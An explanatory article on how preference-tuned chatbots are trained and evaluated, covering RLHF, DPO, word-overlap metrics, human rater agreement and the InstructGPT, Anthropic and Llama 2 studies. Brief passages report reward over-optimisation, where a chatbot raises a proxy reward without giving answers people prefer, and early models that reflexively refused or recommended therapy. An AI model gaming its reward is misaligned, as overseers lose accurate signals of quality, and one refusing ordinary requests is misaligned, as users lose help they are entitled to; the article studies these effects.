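# Evaluating Preference-Tuned Chatbots: Human Votes, Model Judges and Tests of Harmlessness

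## Preference fine-tuning and how its results can be tested

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which its developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Part of that training is preference fine-tuning, in which people, or other language models in their place, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then adjust the chatbot to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The method suits qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as rules, such as clarity or tact. The results are hard to test because no existing program can check these qualities the way it can check a sum. Most tests of chatbots therefore involve collecting more judgements and assessing how far to trust them.

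### How developers make a chatbot

Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model has a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful. If it is given a question, it may continue with more questions, as a web page might.

OpenAI closed much of that gap with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes its three training steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which about 40 contractors wrote example answers and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

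For the second step the contractors ranked answers that the model had produced, between four and nine of them for each prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings yielded a great many comparisons. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Training sets those numbers so that the gap between two of them predicts which answer a person would prefer:

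P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards. If they are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to rank chatbots.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps it close to the supervised fine-tuned version. Steps two and three together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

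The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates people's judgments, and a chatbot can learn to score higher on it without giving answers people prefer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained chatbots against the first reward model while tracking the score from the second. The two scores rose together up to roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that people would like the answers more, and developers need a judge that isn't part of the training.

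A later method, DPO, drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the same goal, high reward with limited drift, and worked out what the best possible chatbot would look like under it. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, an answer's reward is then proportional to the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. The prompt term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so developers can train directly on pairs. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

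By 2026 preference fine-tuning is one of several training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the Instruct version of Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, used about 2.2 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and then about 260,000 pairs for DPO, some of them judged by a GPT model. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 105,000 prompts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this kind of training replaces the reward model with a fixed rule-based checker, which works for mathematics problems or for instructions with a checkable constraint. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) still runs reinforcement learning against a reward model for open-ended quality, "where no deterministic verifier exists", and penalizes over-long answers.

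### Helpful and harmless

Comparing answers requires a definition of "better", and the field mostly uses one that came from Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as it can, asks for details it lacks, and ideally suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed. A harmless one does not offend or discriminate, politely refuses to aid a dangerous act, and takes care where its advice could have serious consequences. In practice, honesty is often grouped with helpfulness. For example, Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest answer.

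The criteria agree on most requests. For example, one sample prompt from Ouyang and colleagues asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Five thoughtful ideas would help the person and harm nobody, while a sneering reply would fail both criteria.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses the example question "How to become a serial killer". One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organised. A rater who looks only at helpfulness should prefer the complete answer, and one who looks only at harmlessness should prefer the refusal. Askell and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the number of people involved, since helping the user can harm someone else. Their definition of helpfulness makes an exception for harmful tasks. That settles what the assistant ought to do, but a rater comparing two answers still has to know which criterion takes priority.

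Within a single project, Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Bai and colleagues instead collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of the two largely fixed this. According to *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), the two aims still conflict inside a reward model trained on both. But the tension now looks less like a simple trade-off, because reward models trained only on harmlessness did better than those trained on helpfulness at helpfulness tests designed to penalise answers that only look helpful.

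### Why open-ended answers have no key

Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no single right answer. Ouyang and colleagues report that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts OpenAI's customers submitted, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%. A request for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal has countless good answers, which may share hardly a sentence. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they are of little use for such requests.

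One way around this problem is to ask only questions that have an answer key. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) noted that generated text is notoriously difficult to evaluate, so they built a multiple-choice test, known as MMLU. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and a model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

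*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a question that an existing answer key can't mark. It starts with an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds (the money supply increases), then adds a follow-up asking for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model with pretraining only, gave "increasing the money supply" three times in slightly different wording. Vicuna-13B, the same model after fine-tuning on conversations, wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs. A reader can tell that Vicuna-13B's reply is more useful, but the answer key covers only the original question.

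Researchers can sometimes build an answer key for a task that looks like a matter of taste. In *FlavourBench*, Chen and Hayretci (2026) ask a model to choose three ingredients out of eight, and a culinary scoring system rates all 56 possible answers in advance. They present this as an alternative to the usual practice of having another model or a small panel judge answers when there is no key. The method requires restricting the task until a computer can list every possible answer, which can't be done for a task such as writing a short story about a bear.

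### Three choices behind every test

Whoever designs an evaluation has to decide where the prompts come from. A fixed set is cheap, and anyone can rerun it, but once the questions are public they can end up in training data, which makes the scores much less meaningful. Fresh prompts avoid most of this problem, but nobody can repeat the test exactly.

A judge can give each answer an absolute score, say from 1 to 10, or make a pairwise comparison by choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with a tie allowed. Absolute scores need a scale that every judge uses in the same way. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise votes for their public site because they thought a large crowd of strangers was unlikely to apply one grading rubric consistently. The drawback of pairwise comparison is that the number of possible pairings grows quickly, from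 15 with six models to 1,225 with 50. Scoring each answer alone avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences, and that the scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results do if the judge changes.

The last decision is who or what judges the answers. An answer key is cheap and consistent where one exists. Human judgment is the standard the other methods are meant to match, but it is slow and expensive. A model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, is fast but has its own faults.

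Three well-known tests show how the choices combine:

| Test | Prompts | Verdict | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Fixed: 15,908 multiple-choice questions | Right or wrong | Answer key |
| MT-Bench | Fixed: 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up | Score out of 10, or pairwise | Usually a model judge |
| Chatbot Arena | Fresh: whatever the visitor types | Pairwise, ties allowed | The visitor |

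Chiang and colleagues use a simpler, two-axis grid that sorts benchmarks by whether their questions are fixed or live and whether answers are measured against a ground truth or human preference. They place MT-Bench under human preference because its model judge is meant to approximate human opinion. The grid also includes a category for live questions with a ground truth, such as those in weekly programming contests.

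### Win rate and agreement rate

The simplest summary of pairwise comparisons is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a stated opponent. Suppose raters compare models A and B on 200 prompts, prefer A on 130 and B on 50, and call the other 20 ties. If ties are excluded, A's win rate is 130 out of 180, or 72%. If each tie counts as half a win, it is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Both conventions are reasonable, but a reader needs to know which one was used.

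The choice of opponent affects a win rate far more. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The same InstructGPT model was preferred only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples to guide it. Averaging win rates over several opponents reduces the problem but does not remove it, because adding a few weak models raises the average of every strong one.

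Agreement rate measures how often two judges, human or model, give the same verdict on the same comparison. If two judges look at ten pairs of answers and pick the same winner in eight, their agreement rate is 80%. Two judges choosing at random would agree about 50% of the time, or 33% if "tie" is a third option. Including ties can change the rate a lot. On first-turn answers in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that human raters agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties left out.

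In the same data, also without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, more often than the humans agreed among themselves. A model judge can exceed the human-to-human figure simply by siding with the majority. If three in four people prefer the first of two answers, two people picked at random will agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a random person 75% of the time.

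## What word-overlap metrics measure and where they fail

An agreement rate can also measure how often people choose the answer that a formula scores higher. By the mid-2010s, the standard formulas were BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for automatic summaries. Both are word-overlap metrics, which score a text by the words and phrases it shares with a reference, usually a text that a person wrote for the same task. They take very little computation and give the same result every time. They work rather well for translation, but with a chatbot's open-ended answers they can rank a dangerous mistake above a correct reply.

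### How BLEU and ROUGE work

BLEU treats a machine translation as good to the extent that it resembles a professional one. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference:

pₙ = matching n-grams in the candidate / all n-grams in the candidate

Matches are "clipped", so an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it appears in any single reference. The text "safe safe safe safe" would otherwise get perfect single-word precision against a reference that contains "safe" once, but clipping lowers its precision to one in four.

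Precision alone would favour very short texts, since a few safe words are easy to match. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Under BLEU, a five-word candidate scored against a ten-word reference loses 63% of its score for being short, even if every word matches. Developers normally sum the counts over a whole test set before dividing, so a BLEU score usually describes a translation system rather than a single sentence.

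Early tests found that BLEU scores closely matched human ratings. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) asked 20 judges to rate, from 1 to 5, English translations of 50 Chinese sentences by three machine systems and two people. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for judges who spoke only English and 0.96 for bilingual judges, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A similar test on Arabic gave 0.98. But each correlation is based on only five averages, two of them for human translators. The results show that BLEU ranked whole systems much as people did, which is far easier than picking the better of two translations of one sentence.

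ROUGE adapts the idea to summaries, where a common fault is leaving something out. ROUGE-n is a recall measure: the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall on its own rewards padding, so researchers often combine it with precision in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

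### A wrong answer that scores well

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and they are. The reference answer is "Yes, it is safe to take these two medicines together." Here is how four possible replies score against it, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

| Reply | Words shared | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, it is not safe to take these two medicines together. | 9 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
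| Combining them poses no danger. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes, it is safe to take these two medicines together, idiot. | 10 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Together medicines two these take to safe is it yes. | 10 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first reply is wrong, but nine of its 11 words occur in the ten-word reference, so its precision is 9/11, its recall is 9/10 and its F1 is 0.86. The second reply is right but has an F1 of 0. BLEU gives the scrambled reply in the last row a very low score, because no two neighbouring words are in the right order, but it still scores the wrong answer above the correct paraphrase. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* includes a scale on which scores above 60 out of 100 mean "quality often better than human", and the wrong reply gets 63. The scale is meant for translation, so this use is unfair, but it shows how little the number means once the task changes.

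Besides correctness, the metrics miss harm, instruction-following and consistency between turns. The insult in the third reply lowers its score only as much as a harmless extra word would. If the user had asked for exactly ten words, the insult would also break that instruction, and the score would not change. Neither formula includes the user's request, so an instruction affects the score only to the extent that the reference reflects it. The formulas also leave out earlier turns, so a chatbot can contradict what it said before and still score well if its latest reply resembles the latest reference.

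Word-overlap metrics can also score an offer to comply with a harmful request above a refusal. If the reference response is "I can't help with that", then "I can help with that" shares four of its five words and gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.80. The refusal "Sorry, but I won't explain how to do this" shares only "I" and gets 0.14.

### Many good answers, few shared words

These examples are contrived, but researchers have found the same weakness in real conversations. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) includes an exchange that begins with a suggestion to see a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active. A model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they have no words in common, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

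To find out how much this matters overall, Liu and colleagues asked 25 computer science volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5, and dropped two whose ratings agreed poorly with the rest. The volunteers rated 100 replies to casual Twitter conversations and 100 to conversations from online chat channels for technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. Each set had five replies to each of 20 conversations, ranging from a randomly chosen remark to a reply that a person wrote for the study.

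On the Twitter conversations, the best overlap metric was a version of BLEU that counts single words and pairs, which had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. ROUGE's correlation was 0.12, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with 100 replies. On the Ubuntu conversations, no metric had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. By comparison, the average ratings from two random groups of the human raters correlated at about 0.95. Averages over a dozen people are steadier than one person's ratings, so 0.95 overstates how closely a single rater would agree with the others, but the gap between the metrics and the human raters is still very large.

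The 0.36 may overstate BLEU's performance, since it fell to 0.20 after the researchers removed punctuation and very common words. This suggests that some of the apparent performance came from matching words that carry little meaning. BLEU was also more sensitive to length than people were. The average score on the same word-and-pair version dropped from 0.074 to 0.042 for replies whose length differed from the reference by about six words or more, while the average human rating barely changed, from 2.66 to 2.57.

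An obvious fix is to collect more references, so that a good answer has more chances to match one. ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, has about 12 human answers per question, and a system's answer is usually scored by its best match with any of them. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard, then tested the metric used to rank it.

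Two entries on a question-answering leaderboard made no attempt to answer the questions. One repeated each question five times and got a ROUGE-L of 16.9 out of 100. The other gave a human answer to an unrelated question and got 15.5. Both scored higher than RAG, a published system that looks up documents before writing, which got 14.1. A second such system got 17.4.

High ROUGE-L scores were no more reliable. On a separate set of questions, Krishna and colleagues' system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question, measured against the other human answers, scored only 21.2. Yet volunteers who saw the two side by side preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with the rest ties. People answering on Reddit can read the earlier answers and may avoid repeating them, which lowers the overlap between human answers. That might account for a few points, but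 it doesn't explain how repeating the question could outscore a real system. Length explains more, since longer outputs get higher ROUGE-L scores, and the system's answers scored lower when the team shortened them.

The volunteers also found the job hard. They needed about two minutes per pair, and many were unfamiliar with the technical subjects. Yet they clearly preferred the human answers, which had lower ROUGE-L scores.

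### When the model is better than the reference

An overlap metric gives its highest score to a copy of the reference, so it cannot reward a text for being better than the reference. This became a practical problem once preference fine-tuning began to work. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model and reinforcement learning much as InstructGPT later did. The posts' own writers had supplied the reference summaries. People preferred the summaries of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the references 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time.

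People preferred the summaries from the models trained on human feedback, but those models got slightly lower ROUGE scores than the models trained by imitation. Some of the preference came from length, since the models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries, but adjusting for length lowered their win rate against the reference summaries by only about five percentage points.

Stiennon and colleagues also checked how often various measures agreed with the labelers, the people hired to compare summaries. Both summaries in each comparison came from the same model, so a measure could not do well just by scoring the stronger model's summaries higher.

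| Agreement with a labeler's choice | Two summaries from the imitation model | Two summaries from the feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

On the imitation model's summaries, ROUGE did no better than always choosing the longer one, and on the feedback model's summaries it did no better than chance. The feedback model's pairs were also harder for the labelers, whose agreement with each other fell by about ten points to 60.4% (a rough estimate, with a standard error of about six points). The reward model did worse on these pairs too, but remained well above chance. ROUGE probably failed here because once most summaries cover the main facts, the remaining differences between them have little to do with which words they share with the reference.

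Using a metric as a target tests it more severely. The same team drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from one model, selected the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model, and asked people to judge the selected summaries. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting by a reward model, and at a much lower level of quality. But when the team pushed reinforcement learning hard enough against one reward model, its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

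References can also be bad. A well-known collection of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail uses the "highlights" from the news sites as its reference summaries. Labelers rated these 5.54 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of the article. The researchers suspected a mistake and looked at 20 cases where the highlights had scored far below the first three sentences. Thirteen left out a key point, often because the headline had already made it, and ten contained information that was not in the article. On that collection, ROUGE partly rewards a model for making the same mistakes.

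### Matching meanings instead of words

BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced, replaces exact matching with a comparison of meanings. It uses BERT, an early language model, to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. Tokens with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures the similarity. With x₁, x₂, … for the reference's vectors and y₁, y₂, … for the candidate's, all scaled to length 1, the score is:

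Recall = average over i of (max over j of xᵢ · yⱼ)

Precision = average over j of (max over i of xᵢ · yⱼ)

F1 then combines the two as before. The score thus measures how similar each token is, on average, to its closest counterpart in the other text.

Comparing vectors partly solves the paraphrase problem. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the former shares the opening words "people like" with the reference. A vector comparison can give credit for the similarity between "imported" and "foreign". For the same reason, "Combining them poses no danger" would no longer score zero.

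Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it generally tracked human judgements better than the older metrics. For translation from German into English, across 16 systems, the correlation with human judgements was 0.971 for BLEU and 0.999 for BERTScore. There were exceptions, such as translation from Turkish into English, where the correlation was 0.66 for BLEU and 0.50 for BERTScore. That comparison covered only five systems, however, and a correlation over so few points can be unreliable.

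BERTScore only partly solves the problem in the medicine example. Nearly every word of "No, it is not safe to take these two medicines together" still has a close counterpart in the reference, and because BERTScore averages over words, a single "not" has a limited effect on the score. The metric also carries over any faults in the reference and still leaves out the prompt. Liu and colleagues had already run into this with older metrics that gave each word one fixed vector. In one of their Twitter conversations, a person writes that they have never felt so sad, and a model replies that it is happy for them. The vector metrics rated that reply highly, probably because the vector for "happy" is close to the one for "welcome", a word in the reference.

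A judge trained on human choices that reads the original text can do better on such details. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the unswapped version higher about 97% of the time. Model judges, which also read the user's request, extend this approach to chatbots.

### Where counting words still works

The criticism of overlap metrics applies to tasks with a wide range of good answers. Translation is different because the source sentence fixes most of what the output should say, and Google Cloud's documentation still explains BLEU to customers of its translation service. Even in translation, Papineni and colleagues found that professionals rendered names identically only about 80% of the time from French and Spanish, and about 60% from Arabic and Chinese. Liu and colleagues suggested that BLEU might also suit a chatbot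 component that turns a fixed plan, such as "confirm the booking for two", into a sentence, but they wanted this checked first.

Overlap counts are also well suited to questions about the words themselves. Krishna and colleagues wanted to know whether their system used the documents it retrieved. Its answers shared 52.3% of their words with those documents. When they gave it random documents instead, its answers still shared 51.2% of their words with the originally retrieved documents, which it had not seen. The small difference showed that the system was ignoring its sources.

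## Comparisons by hired raters

When no formula can measure which of two answers is better, developers can pay people to read both and choose. The result depends on which prompts the raters see, who the raters are, what question they answer and whether they can guess which model wrote each answer. In a controlled human evaluation, developers settle these things in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta used the method on their early chatbots, and OpenAI has since extended it to professionals who judge work that takes most of a day to produce.

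### From prompt to verdict

Evaluators start with prompts that the models have not trained on. Ouyang and colleagues took theirs from OpenAI's customers and split the data by customer, so that similar requests from one customer could not appear in both the training and test sets. Customers had written these prompts for early InstructGPT models, which probably put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team ran a second comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were much the same.

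The InstructGPT project screened candidate raters by asking them to flag sensitive text, rank answers, write replies to delicate prompts, and say which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. For the flagging and ranking, the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own choices. This selects consistent raters, but it also favours people who share the researchers' taste. Bai and colleagues instead spot-checked their crowdworkers' writing, on the theory that people who write well and hold interesting conversations are also good judges of answers.

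Researchers give raters written instructions that define "better". In the final InstructGPT evaluation, labelers were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness, but they could favour a slightly less truthful or harmless answer if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Such instructions can also affect how the chatbot behaves. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged like this partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

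The evaluators then hide the models' names and shuffle the answers, so that a rater who tends to pick the left-hand answer doesn't favour either model. Names matter because people have expectations about them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' ratings of language models reflect expectations more than performance. But the answers themselves can still reveal which model wrote them. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the files but didn't change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

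Finally, the raters pick a winner, rank several answers, or rate the difference on a scale. The scale in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, has seven steps, from "A is much better" through "About the same" to "B is much better". Using more raters per comparison makes the result more reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), one person's ratings had a reliability of only about 0.49 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, while averages over several people were acceptable. Meta used three raters for each pair, after finding in earlier experiments that five made little difference. OpenAI used one for most of its InstructGPT comparisons to save money.

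### Agreement beyond chance

A raw agreement rate flatters the raters, since two people who never read the answers would still agree some of the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract that part:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two raters choose the same answer in 73 of 100 pairs, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. They would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so the score is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.46.

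The hard part is estimating chance agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other, as often happens in safety tests. Say two raters label 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 90 | 4 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 4 | 2 |

Two raters labelling 100 answers as safe or unsafe might each call 94 safe and agree on 92. Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure of agreement beyond chance, estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Two people labelling at random at these rates would agree 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.7% of the time. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, which looks poor.

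Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only occasionally, on hard items. With two categories, its estimate of chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of answers that the raters call safe. Here chance agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 11.3%, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

The same 100 verdicts thus have a low kappa, because the raters barely agree about which answers are unsafe, and a high AC1, because most of the answers were easy. The raters flagged ten answers between them and only two in common. *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* (2025) used AC1 for its own lopsided ratings, on the grounds that it is usually more robust than kappa in such cases. That's a fair reason, but someone worried about rare unsafe answers would also want to know how often the raters agreed on those.

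A related measure, AC2, is for ordered scales and gives partial credit when raters choose nearby options, such as "A is better" and "A is slightly better". *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports AC2 values from 0.52 to 0.87 for people rating how accurate, clear and satisfying to use a chatbot was. Careful raters can still disagree when a task leaves room for taste. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, people agreed most on an image-generation task with a set target and less on two open-ended tasks.

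### What InstructGPT's labelers preferred

In the best-known result from Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation, labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This was a harder test than the comparison between models of equal size, which InstructGPT won 85% of the time. For most purposes, the team compared every model with the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning only. They chose it because it performed near the middle of the group. This was sensible, since a baseline that every model beats can't separate the strong ones.

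The labelers also answered yes-or-no questions about each answer, and their responses help explain the preference. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should use only that text, InstructGPT models made something up in 21% of answers and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT also kept more often to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. The team at first asked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but labelers had to speculate too much about how somebody would use it, so the team switched to narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group.

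Labelers who had produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. So the screening probably doesn't explain the labelers' consistency, although the two groups may not have judged equally hard comparisons.

The second group tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned to please the people who trained it. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The team also tested the reward model by splitting the labelers into five groups, training it on four and testing it on the fifth. It correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers it was trained on and 69.6% of those made by new labelers, so only a little of what it had learned was specific to the labelers it was trained on.

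This is good evidence that the result carries over to similar people. But both groups came from the same vendors. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. Ouyang and colleagues say their labelers don't represent everyone who will use or be affected by the models. Customers had written the prompts, so the labelers also had to infer what those customers wanted.

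### Helpful conversations and harmful ones

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold whole conversations with a model instead of reading single answers. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the crowdworker chose one to continue with. In the helpfulness conversations, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and picked the better reply. In the red-teaming conversations, they deliberately tried to make the model misbehave and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. To compare two finished models, crowdworkers chatted with both at once, and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess.

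The crowdworkers preferred the best model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against concluding much from this, because the writers also supplied the prompts, many of which the researchers call "softball questions". Researchers with long experience of the models expected that they could easily find questions on which people would do better.

The verdicts were rather noisy. Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. Because there was no tie option, they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, so agreement corrected for chance was only about 0.26. The researchers thought this sample was harder than average, and unlike OpenAI, they hadn't selected crowdworkers for agreement. They also noticed that crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that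 didn't work. Even so, the largest reward model trained on these choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which is possible if the model sides with the majority of crowdworkers.

The team also used the two sets of conversations to measure how far helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. They trained each reward model on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. The below-chance scores came from the two ends of that range, where a model was trained on only one kind of comparison. A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would score 50%, so these models had learned a rule that picks the wrong reply more often than not. For example, a model that always scores compliance higher would rank a reply that helps plan a bank robbery above a refusal.

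Larger reward models lost less accuracy on helpfulness when the team gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training. Accuracy fell by 7.4% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. This suggests that much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from failing to tell harmful requests from reasonable ones, a distinction larger models make more reliably.

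The chatbots also showed the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much training on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, since a reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and earns a good harmlessness score on almost any red-teaming prompt.

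The question the team asked raters had made this worse. Because red-teamers always chose the more harmful reply, their conversations got steadily worse, and the data contained no examples of excellent replies to harmful requests, such as explaining the problem and trying to talk the person out of it. When the team had tried asking for the less harmful reply instead, some crowdworkers got confused because they were also supposed to be provoking harm. The measured conflict therefore comes partly from how the researchers collected the comparisons. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem, and the final models were both very helpful and much harder to provoke than models trained for helpfulness alone.

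### Llama 2 against ChatGPT

Meta's evaluation was closer to a direct comparison of products. It used more than 4,000 prompts, some single requests and others the latest turn of a longer conversation. The model that writes the early turns might gain an advantage, so the annotators built these conversations in four ways: with ChatGPT, with Llama 2, by alternating between the two, and by keeping the better reply at each turn. Three raters then judged which answer in each pair was more helpful "while also being safe and honest".

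Against ChatGPT, the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. If ties count as half a win, its win rate is about 52%. With about 4,200 prompts, the 3.5-point gap between wins and losses has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so the lead is probably not due to chance, though it is smaller than the effect of one decision about the set-up.

The choice of system prompt affected Meta's comparison of Llama 2 with ChatGPT. A system prompt is a hidden instruction that a chatbot receives before the conversation starts. ChatGPT did not come with one, so Meta gave it the prompt written for Llama 2, which asks for helpful, safe and positive answers. When Meta repeated the evaluation without giving ChatGPT this prompt, Llama 2's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and on single requests from 36% to nearly 49%. ChatGPT went from roughly level with Llama 2 to clearly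 behind it, although neither model had changed.

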